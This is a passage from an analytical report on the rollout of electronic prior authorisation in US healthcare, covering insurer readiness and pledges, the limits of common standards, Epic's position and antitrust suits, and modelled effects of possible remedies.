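In August 2026 Epic launched the first of the three steps with UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health, a Wisconsin insurer. When clinicians at four health systems (Ochsner, Froedtert ThedaCare, Denver Health and Summit Health) order a service, they can now see whether it needs approval. Epic said sixteen more insurers were testing the connection. Hospitals used to keep their own lists of each insurer's requirements, which took time to maintain and went out of date. A vendor that sold hospitals a better list would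 lose most of that business if every insurer answered these queries reliably.

Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* explains that the second and third steps were not yet running, so staff still had to gather the evidence and submit the request in other ways. The accuracy of the answers also depends on the insurers' data. Epic repeats the query as the appointment approaches, in case the rules have changed.

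Most insurers are not ready for the January deadline. In a WEDI survey reported in TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026), one payer in ten had finished the work, nearly two-thirds were at least halfway, and 17% had not started. Among providers, fewer than one in ten had finished and 7% did not plan to connect.

Providers don't have to use the interfaces, and Medicare gives them only a weak incentive, since a doctor can satisfy its new measure by sending one electronic request in 2027. CMS has proposed making a similar measure mandatory for hospitals from 2028, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Four health systems, including Ochsner and Denver Health, go live*. Ryan Bohochik, an Epic vice president, told the publication that an interface "doesn't actually provide any value" if nobody uses it. An older federal standard for electronic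 requests, X12 278, has existed for years, yet only 40% of prior authorisations were fully electronic in CAQH's latest figures.

The interfaces are also expensive. In an earlier WEDI survey, a quarter of payers expected to spend more than $5 million on them, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs*. A cost of $5 million is $50 a member for an insurer with 100,000 members, but 50 cents for one with 10 million, so small insurers will probably buy the interface from a vendor instead. The rule could therefore create a new kind of firm, a vendor that runs the interface for many insurers and could see requests and decisions across all of them.

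### What insurers have promised

The June 2025 pledge covers employer plans too, but it is voluntary. More than 50 insurers promised to require fewer approvals, explain their decisions clearly, and honour a previous insurer's approvals for 90 days after a patient switches plans. These changes were due in 2026. For 2027, they promised to standardise electronic requests and answer at least 80% of complete ones in real time (MedCity News' *Payers Made a Bold Prior Auth Commitment in 2025*).

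The insurers report eliminating 11% of prior authorisations, or 6.5 million, and more than 15% in Medicare Advantage (Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care*). If 6.5 million is 11%, the starting total was about 59 million. That is not much more than the 52.8 million decisions that Medicare Advantage insurers alone made in 2024, so the survey probably left out many requests or covered less than a year.

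*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that AHIP said the count excluded prescription drugs but did not explain which services insurers had dropped from prior authorisation. Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, had signalled that "public dashboards" would track progress, but none existed by July 2026. The cuts may be real, but outsiders can't tell whether insurers dropped requirements that caused long delays or ones for services they almost always approved.

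In April, insurers agreed to common standards for submitting requests for most medical services, including scans and orthopaedic surgery. They will phase them in from January 1, 2027, according to Thornton (2026), in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*. Eight insurers that had made the original pledge did not sign at first. Medica, one of the eight, said the update "raised a significant technical and operational hurdle". After KFF Health News asked EmblemHealth why it had not signed, the insurer said it would.

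There seems to be no published figure for how close insurers are to the target of answering 80% of electronic requests in real time. Even if they met it, most requests would not be answered in real time unless more offices stopped sending them by fax and phone. For example, if 40% of requests were electronic and all of those were complete, insurers would answer only 32% of all requests in real time.

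### What a common format leaves hidden

Standards should greatly reduce the advantage of having many connections. If a common interface cut the yearly cost of each connection from the $10,000 assumed earlier to $1,000, the larger firm's cost advantage would fall from $9 a request to 90 cents. CMS has also proposed publishing the electronic addresses of insurers' interfaces in one place, so new firms wouldn't have to find them one by one.

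The interfaces show less about how insurers decide. A form might ask how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has had without showing that the insurer requires six. It won't show eviCore's cut-off, or how a particular nurse interprets "inadequate response". The exchange could also hide differences between insurers that doctors can now see on paper, because two insurers could use the same form but apply different thresholds to the answers.

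In an April 2025 rule, CMS put off proposals to make Medicare Advantage insurers disclose more about their internal criteria, according to AONL (2025), an association of nurse leaders. The rule did strengthen the requirement that these insurers honour their own approvals.

An insurer can approve care in advance and still refuse to pay for it. Independent Health, a New York insurer, approved Jocelyn Austin's stay at an addiction treatment centre, then refused the claim, and the centre billed her more than $12,000. The insurer told KFF Health News that the care was inconsistent with what it had approved and that the medical record did not support the bill. A firm that saw both the approval and the claim might have learned to warn the centre about such a mismatch. A common standard for prior authorisation does not give everyone that knowledge.

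The requirement to explain refusals could even help larger firms more than smaller ones. An insurer can comply by citing the criterion the patient didn't meet or explaining why the records were inadequate, so a vendor learns more from each refusal. In the earlier model, the larger firm's lead grew from eight percentage points to about 13 when a vendor could learn a rule from a single outcome. But an office can also use the interfaces to query an insurer's requirements without risking a refusal, so a newcomer with a few customers could collect many forms quickly.

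### Why Epic could gain

If the exchange runs through the EHR, the EHR vendor can see insurers' requirements and decisions as well as the charts, and sometimes the bills, that its software already holds. Epic plans to use AI to interpret insurers' replies and search the record for evidence, and Bohochik told Fierce Healthcare that this "will just be part of the Epic platform". A hospital might then see little reason to pay a separate company for the same work, even if that company's agent were somewhat better.

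Insurers must support the interfaces for other EHR vendors' customers as well as Epic's. In May, CMS (2026) announced a federal effort to adopt electronic prior authorisation that includes Epic, Oracle, athenahealth and MEDITECH. But hospitals rarely change their EHR, so competition between these vendors does little to protect a company that sells agents to Epic's existing customers. That company needs access to the charts in Epic, and the 2024 rule imposes duties on insurers, not on EHR vendors.

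Two lawsuits accuse Epic of restricting such access. Particle Health, a start-up that helps other companies obtain patients' records, sued Epic in a New York federal court in September 2024. Particle competes with Epic in "payer platforms", software that gives insurers access to patient records. It alleges that Epic cut off dozens of Particle's customers, delayed approving new ones and publicly portrayed the company as a security risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*. The dispute centres on Carequality, a network through which healthcare organisations exchange records.

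PYMNTS reports that Epic denies wrongdoing and says it acted to protect patients' privacy and security. That defence is plausible, because a company that obtained charts under false pretences could do serious harm, and a record holder needs some way to stop it. Much therefore depends on whether Epic held Particle's customers to the same standards as similar users who posed no threat to its business.

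In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald allowed Particle's main monopoly claims against Epic to proceed, along with a claim of interference with its contracts, and dismissed others (Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025)). She found that some of the alleged conduct could suggest that Epic had acted against its own short-term interests (MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025)). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so Particle still has to prove them. Later that month the companies were arguing about what evidence they must exchange. No final ruling appears to have followed.

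Texas sued Epic in state court in December 2025, alleging that Epic locks hospitals into its software and uses its control of their records to keep out competitors. The state says Epic's systems hold the records of more than 325 million patients, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge* (2025). That figure shows how widely hospitals use Epic, but it isn't a market share, since a patient can have records with several vendors.

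Epic called the allegations "pretextual and baseless" and said it would ask the court to dismiss the case, Medical Economics (2026) reported in January. Epic argues that the conduct Texas describes would not break antitrust law even if the state proved it. The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*, an undated entry in a legal database, lists the case as pending.

Neither case is about prior authorisation, but a ruling against Epic could make it harder for the company to favour its own agents. Particle says its customers have already lost access, which a court can check against records and messages, whereas the government in the UnitedHealth case had to predict what a merged company would do.

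### What stronger remedies would do

Governments and insurers could go beyond a common format in several ways. The earlier model of how firms learn the rule for each combination of payer, plan, service and patient type, with its original assumptions, gives a rough idea of the effect of each measure. The smaller firm handles a million requests a year and the larger one ten million.

| Change | Smaller firm knows rules for | Larger firm knows rules for |
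|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 88% |
| Software can read 90% of the rules | 98% | 99% |
| Shared criteria leave a tenth as many combinations | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Shared criteria leave a hundredth as many combinations | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Insurers drop half of the common approvals | 67% of those left | 80% of those left |
| Insurers drop half of the rare approvals | 89% of those left | 93% of those left |

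Machine-readable policies, which software can apply without interpreting prose, would do the most to close the gap. They would have to include the conditions for approval as well as the documents an insurer wants. Many insurers would find this hard. In an early 2025 survey reported by HIT Consultant, payers named digitising their policies as one of their three biggest difficulties. Some insurers would also need permission from the companies that own their criteria. The 90% in the table is optimistic if much of what matters is unwritten.

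Partial agreement on criteria could widen the gap between larger and smaller firms, because a larger firm would then see enough cases of each rare type to learn the rule for it, while a smaller firm still would not. The smaller firm would catch up only if agreement were much wider. Employers would then lose some choice over their plans, and whoever owned the common criteria could gain power over everyone who needed them. Regulators might also object if competing insurers jointly decided what care to refuse.

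The effect of having fewer approval requirements depends on which ones insurers drop. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says insurers have stopped requiring approval for services with clear clinical guidelines and consistent use by doctors, which are probably among the easier requests. Removing these common, predictable requests saves offices a lot of work but leaves the harder ones, where experience matters more. Dropping the many requirements that only one insurer imposes would help small vendors more.

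None of these changes would expose insurers' unwritten practice directly. Insurers could expose it by publishing anonymised decisions for each service, with the criterion the patient didn't meet and the result of any appeal. Newcomers could then learn from everyone's cases rather than only their own customers'. Doctors might tailor their requests to the published patterns, though, and insurers would have to group some results because rare cases could identify patients. In July 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would make Medicare Advantage insurers report data on refusals to the government, along with a list of every service that needs approval. Totals for each service would help newcomers much less than individual decisions.

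Vendors that aren't part of an EHR company would also need fair access to charts. Federal law forbids EHR developers to interfere unreasonably with the exchange of records, and regulators could enforce it against a developer that gave its own agent faster or fuller access than competitors' agents. Regulators would need evidence of how the interfaces work in practice. CMS has proposed that insurers report from 2028 how often providers use the new connections. If the reports also identified the software behind each request, regulators could see whether independent agents were able to use the connections or only those of the large EHR vendors.
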